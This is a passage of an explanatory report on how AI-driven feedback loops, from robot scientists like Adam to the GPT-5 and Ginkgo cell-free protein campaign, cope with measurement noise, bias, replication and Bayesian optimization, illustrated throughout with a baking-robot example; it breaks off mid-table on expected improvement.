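# Can AI systems learn reliably from noisy, incomplete and unpredictable real-world feedback?

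## What a feedback loop is and how its results can mislead

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system acts, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action. A cook who tastes the soup and then adds salt is using one. AI examples include a laboratory robot that picks its next chemical mixture based on the yields of earlier ones, a program that adjusts a shop's prices based on yesterday's sales, and a language model that rewrites software based on test scores. Such systems can discover things that nobody has written down. But real results contain errors and gaps, and a system will act on a wrong result as readily as on a correct one. How reliably an AI system learns this way depends on the kind of error in its results and on whether the people running the loop can detect it.

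### The parts of the loop

Take a baking robot that tries to make a loaf rise as high as possible by adjusting the water in the dough. One turn of its loop has five steps:

1. Propose: the robot picks a recipe to try, say 340 g of water to 500 g of flour, up from 325 g.
2. Act: it weighs, mixes and bakes.
3. Measure: a laser gauge reads the height of the loaf as 113 mm.
4. Interpret: the software compares 113 mm with yesterday's 109 mm and works out how much of the difference to credit to the water.
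5. Update: the software stores that conclusion, and the next proposal starts from it.

Automated laboratories run the same cycle with more machinery. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) splits it into seven steps, one of which translates the chosen experiment into a protocol that the equipment can execute. King treats every step as a possible point of failure. Software can translate a sound design into the wrong instructions for the instrument, a robot can issue the right command but fail to carry it out physically, and a statistical analysis can be mathematically correct but address the wrong question. Suppose the baking robot's water valve clogs, so that a request for 340 g delivers 325 g. The log then records the height produced with 325 g as the result for 340 g, and nothing in the log shows the error.

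Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, adds a step after the update to limit the final claim to what the evidence supports. The robot's results might support the claim that 340 g gives a taller loaf than 325 g with this flour in this oven. They don't support the claim that wetter dough makes better bread, partly because height is only a proxy measurement, a quick stand-in for the quality that matters to whoever eats the loaf. Li calls moving from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift". The framework is conceptual and the paper doesn't test it experimentally, but the distinction seems sound without a test.

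An update can change three things, and mistakes are much easier to undo in some than in others. The mildest kind of update adds to the information the system works from, such as a table of past heights, notes in a language model's prompt, or a surrogate model (a statistical model, fitted to past results, that predicts how untried recipes will turn out and estimates its own uncertainty). If one height turns out to be wrong, someone can delete that row and refit the model. An update can also change a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. A false result then leaves small changes scattered across a vast number of weights, which can't simply be deleted, so the usual remedy is to go back to a copy from before the training. Finally, the system can rewrite its own instructions or code, as self-improving agents do. A lucky result may then alter how the system proposes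 and interprets everything afterwards. For example, if the robot makes a mistake in rewriting the routine that reads the gauge, every later height will be wrong.

### True value, bias and noise

DePaul University's *Ideal Measurement Model* treats a measurement as a sum:

result = true value + bias + noise

In symbols, *xᵢ = μ + b + eᵢ*, where *i* numbers the measurements. Noise, *eᵢ*, is random error that differs from one measurement to the next. Bias, *b*, shifts every result by the same amount, so it has no subscript. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that over repeated measurements "varies in an unpredictable manner". Its definition of systematic error, the formal name for bias, covers error that varies predictably as well as constant error.

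The University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* illustrates both with a pipette, a glass tube for dispensing a fixed volume of liquid. If the maker has put the 10 ml mark at 10.01 ml, individual doses will vary, and some will fall below 10.00 ml, but the average of many doses will be close to 10.01 ml.

Averaging works on noise because independent errors partly cancel. If each error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ, the sum of *n* of them has variance *n*σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*, and the noise left in the average has standard deviation σ/√*n*. The average of *n* copies of *b*, on the other hand, is just *b*. Suppose a recipe's loaves have a true mean height of 110 mm, the gauge reads 3 mm too high, and the noise is 5 mm:

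| Loaves averaged | Noise left in the average | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 mm | 3 mm | 5.8 mm |
| 4 | 2.5 mm | 3 mm | 3.9 mm |
| 25 | 1 mm | 3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| 100 | 0.5 mm | 3 mm | 3.04 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.05 mm | 3 mm | 3.0004 mm |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the noise squared and the bias squared. Averaging a hundred loaves cuts the noise tenfold but doesn't change the bias. The average will fall between 112 and 114 mm about 95% of the time, so the robot gets a narrow range that almost certainly excludes the true value. According to a statistics textbook from Macmillan, averaging reduces variation, but bias has no equally simple remedy and requires a better instrument.

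Someone who knows the size of a bias can subtract it. In the Tartu example, a chemist who relies on the maker's tolerance of ±0.03 ml has a standard uncertainty of 0.017 ml from calibration. Calibrating the pipette itself put its volume at 10.006 ml and cut that uncertainty almost tenfold, to 0.0018 ml. But according to the course, determining a bias can take a very large effort, and a reasonable effort often doesn't settle whether there is a bias at all.

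The √*n* rule also depends on the repeats being independent, and Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty* (2015) warns that dividing by √*n* is only sometimes right. The robot's 5 mm of noise might consist of 4 mm of real variation between loaves and 3 mm of jitter in the gauge (the squares add, so 16 + 9 = 25). Taking a hundred readings of a single loaf reduces the jitter to 0.3 mm but leaves the 4 mm unchanged, for a total error of 4.01 mm. Taking one reading from each of a hundred loaves reduces the total error to 0.5 mm. Both procedures take a hundred readings, but only the second produces replicates, which are independent repeats of the same experiment under the same intended conditions.

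Timing matters for a similar reason. According to the University of Tartu course, some effects that are systematic within a day become random over a longer period. If the kitchen is warm on Tuesday, every loaf baked that day rises a bit more, and averaging a hundred of them doesn't remove the error. Spreading twenty loaves over twenty days turns much of that error into noise, which averaging can reduce.

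Bias does less harm than the table suggests when a loop only compares options. If the gauge reads every loaf 3 mm high, the error cancels out when the robot compares two recipes, and it still picks the one that gives the taller loaf. Bias is dangerous when it differs between the options. Suppose the laser overstates the height of glossy crusts, and wetter dough bakes glossier. The robot will then drift towards glossier loaves, and more repeats will make the false gain look more certain.

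### Results that are missing, late or moving

The equation assumes that a result arrives, that it arrives before the next decision, and that the instrument and the thing it measures both stay the same. Many everyday situations break at least one of these assumptions.

A missing result is one for which no value was recorded. If a restaurant leaves comment cards on its tables, diners who walk out halfway through the meal don't fill them in, so the average rating makes the food look better than it was. The missing cards bias the average because the reason they are missing is related to what the diners thought of the food. Losing cards to spilled coffee would leave the restaurant with less information but wouldn't bias the average.

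A censored result is known only to lie above or below some limit. If a bathroom scale stops at 150 kg, a heavier person can learn from it only that they weigh at least 150 kg. Recording that person's weight as 150 kg makes a group's average too low, and so does discarding the reading.

Results can arrive too late to guide the next decision. A gardener might fertilize the lawn on Monday, see no change on Wednesday and fertilize it again. If the grass is scorched a week later, the gardener still won't know whether one dose would have been right.

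Drift is a change over time, as when a kitchen scale's spring slackens over the years. The definition in JCGM's *instrumental drift* covers only changes in the instrument's properties, not changes in the quantity being measured. In a feedback loop, both count as drift, because flour going stale moves the readings in much the same way as a spring going slack. NIST's *Drift*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, lists heat build-up in the instrument as a frequent cause of short-term drift. If the baking robot adds 5 g more water each day while its gauge creeps upwards by 0.5 mm a day, after ten days the log shows a 5 mm gain that rises in step with the water, although the bread hasn't changed. NIST recommends measuring in an order that cancels steady drift. Two recipes, A and B, can be measured in the order A, B, B, A, which gives both the same average date, so a steady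 creep adds the same amount to each recipe's average.

Finally, outcomes can change in response to the system itself. If a navigation app finds a quiet road and sends thousands of drivers down it, the road gets busy and the travel time the app measured is no longer accurate. King argues that science is well suited to AI because, although experiments are noisy and hard to understand, the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone, as rivals in business, politics or cybersecurity may be. That seems right, but the absence of deception removes only one source of error, and a feedback loop that runs in a market may not have that advantage.

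### Three checks for reliable learning

Because a feedback loop can go wrong in so many ways, a rising score is weak evidence that it has learned anything. A loop learns reliably if it does better with true results than when those results are shuffled or withheld, if its gains hold up in new measurements, and if more data brings it closer to the truth.

A shuffled-feedback control tests whether the system uses its results at all. The experimenter randomly reassigns the real heights among the recipes, so the numbers look just as plausible but no longer match the recipes that produced them. If the robot still finds an equally good recipe, the heights contributed nothing, and its software probably had a decent recipe built in. Withholding the heights altogether shows how well the robot does with that built-in knowledge alone. If it does worse with shuffled heights than with none, the heights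 are at least influencing its choices.

Retesting the best result guards against luck. Suppose the robot tries twenty equally good recipes, bakes one loaf of each and picks the recipe with the tallest loaf. With 5 mm of noise, that loaf will measure on average about 9 mm above the common mean, purely by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and measuring a few new loaves from the winning recipe will expose it. Measuring them with a different gauge is better still, because the old one will repeat any bias it has.

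The most demanding of these tests is checking that more data brings the system closer to the truth, because someone has to know the truth. The table above shows a system failing this test, with the total error falling at first and then staying at 3 mm however many loaves the robot bakes. As a reference value, JCGM accept a measurement standard of negligible uncertainty or a value fixed by convention. For the robot, this could mean placing a steel block of known height under the laser. Elsewhere, the reference may be a simulation or a scientific question that people have already answered. A robot with the gloss-prone laser would pass the shuffling test, because it does use its heights, and new loaves measured with the same laser would confirm its gains. Only a height from another source would reveal the laser's error.

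### From Adam to present systems

Machines have analysed scientific data since the 1960s, when the Stanford program DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from measurements people had already made. According to King, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues.

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a complete feedback loop run on a real organism. A robot worked out what certain yeast genes do by growing strains that each lacked a gene. Its method of choosing experiments cut costs threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random, and it was competitive with human performance. The researchers could check the robot's results because the experiments reconstructed parts of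 a model they had built beforehand.

Adam, the robot scientist that the group commissioned at the end of 2005, looked for answers that nobody yet knew. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes its loop. Adam's software held a logical model of yeast metabolism, in which some enzymes had no known gene. For each of these enzymes, the software looked up the genes that make it in other organisms, searched for the most similar genes in yeast, and proposed that one of them makes the enzyme there. It then deduced which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain without that gene. The robot grew the altered strain and a normal one, each with and without the nutrient, in several replicates. It could set up up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days.

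Adam used replicates to deal with noise. It arranged its samples in a Latin square, a layout in which each treatment appears once in every row and column, so that a warm edge of the plate couldn't favour one strain. It measured growth by proxy, recording how much light the culture blocked.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. People then verified three of the conclusions with fresh measurements from conventional manual experiments, and found support for six more in the literature.

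One of the 20 shows how the interpret step can go wrong. Adam predicted that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase, ran assays with 11 nutrients, and found the growth pattern it expected. But the gene makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same pattern. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect, though they allow that the gene might do both jobs. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so the right explanation was missing from the list of possibilities. More replicates or a better instrument would not have added it, and the growth readings may already have been perfectly accurate.

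King, who helped to build the robot Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. He traces today's self-driving laboratories to its successor, Eve, which screened potential drugs. These laboratories now synthesise inorganic materials and engineer proteins. Language-model agents also help with experiments. Coscientist (2023) searches documentation, writes code and operates chemistry equipment. Robin (2026) proposes biological experiments and revises its hypotheses from the data, though people still do at least part of the physical work. King says humans still largely fix the instruments, objectives and permitted actions in advance.

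The shuffling test matters more for language models than it did for Adam. Adam's background knowledge was stored in an explicit logical model, and its records linked each conclusion to the experiments behind it. A language model has learned a large part of the scientific literature in training, so when it proposes a sensible next experiment, the proposal may depend heavily on the last result or not at all.

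## Working out what a result costs and how often to repeat it

Before a loop starts, its operator can measure how noisy the results will be and work out how many repeats each decision needs. If there are too few, the loop will base decisions on random variation, but unnecessary repeats use up money that could have paid for new experiments.

### Measuring the noise first

Suppose a tasting panel now scores the baking robot's loaves out of 100. To measure the noise, the operator bakes one recipe several times before the loop begins and takes the standard deviation of the scores. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) recommends that every automated laboratory report this figure. It advises against running the repeats back to back, and suggests running a randomly chosen experiment before each one, because in a real run each experiment follows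 a different one. For the robot, that means baking other recipes between the repeats, so that dough left in the mixer affects the repeated loaves as much as it will affect loaves in the real run.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the noise. If five loaves have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true noise could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29 points (a 95% confidence interval). Ten loaves narrow the range to 7–18 points and twenty to 8–15. Once the loop is running, the robot keeps improving the estimate by baking one unchanging recipe every day as a reference sample. The scores for this recipe also reveal days on which every result has shifted.

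Because of such shifts, it helps to split the noise into two parts. A batch is the loaves baked on one day from one sack of flour. Scores vary within a batch with standard deviation σ, and the batches themselves differ with standard deviation τ. To separate the two, the operator bakes *m* loaves in each of several batches. The average variance within batches gives σ². The variance between batch averages is τ² + σ²/*m*, because averaging *m* loaves reduces the noise within a batch but doesn't remove it. If ten loaves per batch give a variance of 100 within batches and 26 between batch averages, then σ is 10 points and τ² = 26 − 100/10 = 16, so τ is 4 points.

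### How many repeats a comparison needs

Leave the batches aside for a moment and compare two recipes, with *n* loaves of each. Each average has noise σ/√*n*, so the difference between the two averages has noise σ√(2/*n*), its standard error. Two equally good recipes will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, which makes 1.96 the threshold for a test at the 5% level. Now suppose one recipe really is better by δ points. For the measured difference to clear the threshold 80% of the time (what statisticians call 80% power), δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

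*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

With noise of 10 points and a difference of 5 to detect, that comes to 63 loaves of each recipe.

| Difference to detect | Loaves per recipe, noise 10 | Loaves per recipe, noise 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 4 |
| 5 points | 63 | 16 |
| 2.5 points | 252 | 63 |
| 1 point | 1,570 | 393 |

The formula assumes the noise level is known, so the smallest counts in the table are slightly too low. Halving the noise cuts the number of loaves needed by three quarters, so a better instrument or a steadier procedure is often worth the expense.

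With four loaves per recipe, the test would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the 5-point difference. A measured gain would have to exceed 13.9 points to pass the threshold, so any gain that passed would be at least 2.8 times the true one.

### Why repeats within one batch are not enough

When batches differ, the error in a recipe's average over *k* batches of *m* loaves becomes √(τ²/*k* + σ²/*km*). Baking more loaves per batch reduces only the second term, so reducing the first requires more batches.

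| Layout, 100 loaves each time | Error in the average |
|---|---|
| 100 loaves in one batch | 4.1 points |
| 10 loaves in each of 10 batches | 1.6 points |
| 1 loaf in each of 100 batches | 1.1 points |

Software that treats the hundred loaves from one batch as independent will calculate an error of 1.0 point when the actual error is 4.1. If the robot bakes a hundred loaves of recipe A on Monday and a hundred of recipe B on Tuesday, and the recipes are equally good, the standard test will still show a significant difference about 63% of the time, although its stated false-alarm rate is 5%.

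Baking both recipes in every batch avoids this, because the day's shift affects both equally and cancels when they are compared. It still takes several batches to learn whether B's advantage holds with another sack of flour. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about regenerative medicine, where a cell's earlier handling affects its present state. To test whether a result transfers, researchers need to repeat the experiment with independently prepared cultures or batches, or in different laboratories.

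A new batch usually costs more than an extra measurement, so taking only one measurement per batch isn't always best. If starting a batch costs *c* times as much as one measurement, the most precise layout for a given budget has *m* = √*c* × σ/τ measurements per batch. When a new batch costs as much as 16 loaves, this gives 4 × 10/4 = 10 loaves per batch. When it costs the same as one loaf, the best number is two or three.

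### Repeating an old experiment or trying a new one

Every repeat uses a slot that could have gone to an untried recipe. Suppose the true scores of possible recipes have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the robot can bake 100 loaves before it has to pick a winner. The table shows the winner's average advantage over a typical recipe, ignoring batch effects.

| Recipes tried | Loaves of each | True gain, noise 10 | Measured gain, noise 10 | True gain, noise 2 |
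|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| 25 | 4 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

When the noise is low, the robot should try as many recipes as it can and repeat none. When the noise is twice the spread between recipes, baking about four loaves of each works best. The fourth column shows how much the winner's curse can inflate the apparent gain. A robot that bakes one loaf of each recipe will see a gain of 28 points when the real gain is under 6.

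A loop can also decide after each experiment whether to repeat an earlier one or try something new. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) fits a surrogate model to noisy computer simulations and calculates how much each possible next run would reduce the model's average uncertainty over the whole range of inputs. In one illustration with data at five points, repeating an existing point reduces uncertainty more than testing a new one only when the noise in the untested gaps is high enough. Testing a new point also has a delayed benefit, because the loop can repeat it later. The method therefore looks several runs ahead, and longer horizons favour more repeats.

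Repeating runs at the same points also reduces computation, because the time needed to fit this kind of model grows with the cube of the number of distinct points. Fitting a thousand runs at a hundred points takes about a thousandth of the time of fitting a thousand runs at a thousand points. The method is designed to make the model accurate everywhere. A loop meant only to find the best recipe needs a different acquisition rule, the formula that picks the next experiment.

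### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks faced these choices on a large scale when they connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the campaign, which aimed to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The test protein glows, so an instrument can estimate the yield from the brightness.

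In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, and software rejected any design the robots couldn't run. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and sent back the yields. Each plate held 78 mixtures with four replicates of each, plus controls and reference samples of the purified protein.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from its training alone |
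| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis tools, the previous record-holder's paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric written by experts to rank the designs |

These rounds add up to 480 plates over six months. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Either way, the laboratory produced many results, but GPT-5 had only five chances in those six months to design a new round from earlier results.

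In its notes on round 0, GPT-5 pointed out that replicates on the same plate varied by more than 40% of their average. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming. The typical variation fell to 17%. By the formula above, achieving the same improvement by adding replicates would have taken about five and a half times as many.

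Even so, four replicates with 17% noise are enough to reliably tell two mixtures apart only if their yields differ by about a third or more. To detect smaller effects, GPT-5 had to pool results from many mixtures. In round 5, for instance, mixtures containing the cheap additive spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures got spermidine, so they may also have differed in other ways. Smith and colleagues say such observations need further experiments.

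Plates also seem to have differed from one another. For two of the best mixtures, the standard deviations across eight replicates were 53% and 74% of the average, far above the typical 17% within a plate. A plate normally held four replicates of a mixture, so the eight probably came from more than one plate.

The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, set by Olsen and colleagues. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Smith and colleagues measured these results in fresh reactions, which gives some protection against the winner's curse. They used four 2 ml tubes per mixture. The standard error of the new yield is about 0.15 grams per litre, so noise between replicates is unlikely to explain the gain of 0.65.

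The comparison with the old record is weaker because the figures for the old mixture come from Olsen and colleagues' report, so any difference between the two laboratories counts as part of the gain. But even if such differences explained all of the new mixture's higher yield, it would still save about 23%, because it costs about $1,283 a litre ($422 a gram at 3.04 grams per litre), against $1,676 for the old one.

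The campaign also took a good deal of human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the DNA and cell extract, bought the new ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines and ran the tube experiments by hand. Results jumped in round 3, but too many things changed at once to tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's use of earlier results. OpenAI acknowledges that the laboratory work needed experienced people and that the result covers one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them.

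### What a result costs in different fields

The ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction cost about 3 cents, at $1,283 a litre. Few physical experiments are this cheap. *Scaling Science* (2026) lists the usual limits as the samples an experiment uses up, the instruments it occupies, and the time reactions or growing cells take.

| Source of feedback | Time to a result | Main cost | Main source of noise |
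|---|---|---|---|
| Program test | Often seconds or minutes | Computing | None if the program and test are deterministic |
| Chemistry in flow | About 2 minutes per sample in fast systems | 0.06–0.2 ml of material | Ageing chemicals, fouled tubes |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | About 20 hours, with hundreds of reactions at once | About 3 cents of ingredients, plus plates, robots and staff | Dispensing, differences between plates |
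| Yeast cultures | About 4 days in the robot scientist Adam | Strains, nutrients, incubator time | Differences between cultures and positions on the plate |
| Clinical outcomes | Months to years | Recruiting, treating and following patients | Differences between patients |

In flow chemistry, the ingredients react as they move through a narrow tube, so one sample can follow closely behind another. However, a system's actual speed can be far below its advertised speed. Volk and Abolhasani report that one of their systems could take 1,200 measurements an hour, but took about 100 with slower reactions. They add that fast data collection often can't make up for imprecise experiments.

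Clinical trials are expensive partly because each patient's outcome gives so little information about the treatment. If a drug lowers the rate of heart attacks from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Researchers may have to follow many of them for years.

Automation can lower the cost per result. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, expects to go from spending 95% on overheads such as staff and buildings to spending 90% on reagents, and to get ten times as much data per dollar. Ginkgo sells autonomous laboratories, so this is a vendor's estimate. The extra data also has to be verified and interpreted. People still do this at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley that works about 100 times as fast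 as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*.

### Does cheap checking explain faster progress?

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 review by Zitnik, Ada Fang and three others, argues that much of the difference between fields comes from how slow and expensive it is to check a result. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no expense, often as soon as it appears, so systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, every test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

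*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) also finds that AI discovery has advanced fastest where results can be checked formally, automatically and with few resources. But the same fields tend to have precisely stated goals, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the checking or the goals matter more.

In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), language models wrote programs that construct formulas for numerical simulation, and an automatic checker tested each program. When the models received detailed results from earlier attempts, 55.0% of their programs passed, against 13.3% for random search. Models without those results did not significantly beat random search. The feedback clearly helped, but a search built on human expertise reached 50.0%, so knowledge of the problem helped almost as much. Checking was equally cheap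 throughout, so the experiment can't show how much progress would slow if it became expensive.

In the GPT-5 campaign, a generate-and-score approach found better mixtures for cell-free synthesis, which has a cheap test with a numerical result. This offers some support from within biology, but it is only one case, and a cheaper mixture is easier to score than an explanation of a disease.

Zitnik's argument is stronger if it includes errors as well as price. *NOVA* (2026) points out that a proof checker rules out false positives, at least relative to the formal statement it checks, whereas laboratory tests can accept bad candidates and reject good ones. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good, and a laboratory test detects 80% of good candidates but also passes 5% of bad ones. Testing a thousand candidates gives on average 0.8 true discoveries and 50 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the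 apparent discoveries are real. If errors are independent between rounds, retesting everything that passed raises the share to about 20%, and a third round raises it to about 80%. A proof checker reaches 100% in one round, so the laboratory would need more rounds even if both tests were free.

Checking takes a lot of effort in some parts of mathematics, too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a computer can easily test a proposed counterexample, but people still have to judge whether a new conjecture is interesting. When an AI system writes an argument in ordinary language, specialists may have to read it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats their time as the scarce resource and says that language models acting as judges can't reliably establish that a scientific result is valid.

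One reply to Zitnik is that biology could also have cheap checks if simulations replaced slow experiments. *A World Model of the Virtual Cell* proposes a model that simulates what a cell might do under any intervention. Zitnik's own lab is working on the idea, and its *Artificial Intelligence for Science and Medicine* announces a paper in *Cell* on AI systems that simulate how biological systems respond to interventions.

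A simulator costs little to run, but its errors are mostly bias, which more runs won't remove. It also learns from imperfect laboratory data. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) say in *VCWorld* that data quality, gaps in coverage and batch effects limit how well existing virtual-cell models generalise. King sees a similar limit in planning experiments, where computer checks can rule out many invalid protocols but can't establish that an experiment will work.

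The more modest version of the reply looks sound. According to Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026), the near-term aim is to filter out weak drug ideas early, and animal studies and clinical trials would continue. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drug candidates work, and a simulator passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The laboratory would then test 206 candidates, of which 8 work. That saves almost 800 laboratory tests but loses 2 good drugs. If all 206 were accepted without laboratory tests, 198 of them would be useless.

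## Choosing the next experiment from uncertain results

Many automated laboratories choose their next experiment by Bayesian optimization, which applies an acquisition rule to the predictions of a surrogate model. Some let a language model choose instead, as the GPT-5 campaign did. Bayesian optimization is easier to inspect because every choice follows from a formula, so it is also possible to calculate what happens when the operator misjudges the noise.

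### The surrogate model

Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, divide the loop into six steps: collect some initial results, fit the surrogate model, score the candidates with the acquisition rule, pick the one with the highest score, run that experiment, and add the result to the data and refit. The loop continues until the results stop improving or reach a target.

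The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For each recipe it gives a bell curve, whose centre is the best estimate of the recipe's true score and whose width is the uncertainty. It also assumes that similar recipes get similar scores, so one loaf changes the estimates for its neighbours too. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly two recipes are linked. A common choice is

correlation = exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²)

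where *d* is the distance between the recipes and *ℓ*, the length scale, controls how far the influence of a result reaches. With a length scale of 15 g of water, recipes 10 g apart have a correlation of 0.80, but for recipes 45 g apart it is only 0.01. A loaf made with 340 g of water therefore says a lot about 350 g and almost nothing about 385 g. Software normally estimates the length scale from the data.

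When recipes differ in several settings, the distance between them depends on the units. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give the example of a reactor whose pressure ranges from 100,000 to 1,000,000 pascals while the fraction of one ingredient ranges from 0.1 to 0.2. In these units, pressure determines almost all of the distance between two experiments, so the operator has to rescale both settings before calculating it.

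The model also needs a prior guess, which is the score it predicts before it has any data. Its predictions return to this guess for recipes far from those tested. A high guess makes untested recipes look promising, and a low one keeps the robot near recipes it has already tried. One group growing thin films of strontium titanate picked a new guess at random before every experiment, between the worst and best results so far, to stop the search from getting stuck. They obtained high-quality films after 44 runs.

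Finally, the operator sets the model's noise term to the estimated noise. This estimate has to include variation between samples and errors in the automated analysis, as well as jitter in the instrument.

### One update with the right noise and the wrong noise

Suppose the robot's prior guess for a recipe is 50 points, with an uncertainty of 10, and its first loaf scores 70. The update moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

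new estimate = prior guess + *g* × (reading − prior guess)

*g* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If the noise is 10 points, *g* is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5 and the new estimate is 60. The new variance is the old one multiplied by 1 − *g*, so the uncertainty falls from 10 to 7.1.

If the operator wrongly sets the noise to 2, *g* becomes 100/104, or 0.96. The estimate rises to 69.2 and the stated uncertainty falls to 2.0. The software then reports a 95% interval of 65.4 to 73.1, but the true score has only about a 19% chance of lying inside it. If the operator instead sets the noise too high, at 50, the estimate rises only to 50.8, and the robot learns very little from a good loaf.

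Users can easily set the noise level too low. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, a setting called alpha specifies the noise variance. Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain that when results are scaled to a variance of 1, alpha values between 0.000001 and 0.0001 serve mainly to keep the arithmetic stable. In the baking example, noise accounts for half the variance of the readings, so alpha should be 0.5. Setting it to 0.0001 would mean assuming that the tasting panel's scores are accurate to 0.14 points.

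### How the wrong noise changes the next choice

One common acquisition rule is the upper confidence bound:

UCB = *μ* + *κσ*

Here *μ* is the predicted score, *σ* is its uncertainty, and *κ* sets how much the rule favours uncertain recipes. A laboratory growing carbon nanotubes used this rule to search four settings and found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

Suppose the loaf that scored 70 contained 340 g of water. The robot can repeat that recipe, try 350 g, or bake an unrelated rye loaf with a prior guess of 56 and an uncertainty of 10. The table uses *κ* = 2.

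| Next loaf | Prediction, noise set to 10 | UCB | Prediction, noise set to 2 | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 g again | 60 ± 7.1 | 74.1 | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 73.2 |
| 350 g | 58 ± 8.2 | 74.5 | 65.4 ± 6.2 | 77.8 |
| Rye | 56 ± 10 | 76.0 | 56 ± 10 | 76.0 |

The robot tries the rye loaf if it assumes the right noise level, but otherwise it bakes a close variant of the lucky loaf, because the lucky loaf's inflated estimate also raises the variant's. Repeating the 340 g recipe would probably expose the mistake, but its score has fallen from 0.4 points below the variant's to 4.6 points below. The robot may keep exploring around a chance result for some time before further readings bring the estimates back down.

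### Expected improvement and the lucky record

Expected improvement, another popular rule, asks by how much a candidate is likely to beat a benchmark *B*, usually the best result so far. It averages over everything the candidate might score, counting any score below the benchmark as zero improvement:

EI = *σ* [*z*Φ(*z*) + *φ*(*z*)], where *z* = (*μ* − *B*)/*σ*

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*, and *φ*(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. A recipe can have a high EI because its predicted score is high or because that prediction is very uncertain.

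The rule was designed for computer simulations without noise, where *B* is known exactly. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) explain that noisy results cause problems for the rule because nobody knows the true score of the best recipe so far. If the robot uses the raw record of 70 as its benchmark, every candidate has to beat a score that was probably raised by luck. A common fix is to replace the record with the model's estimate, here 60. The table compares both versions with Letham and colleagues' method, noisy expected improvement, when the noise is correctly set to 10.

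| Next loaf | EI, benchmark 70 | EI, benchmark 60 | Noisy EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 g again | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 350 g | 0.27 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Rye | 0.37 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

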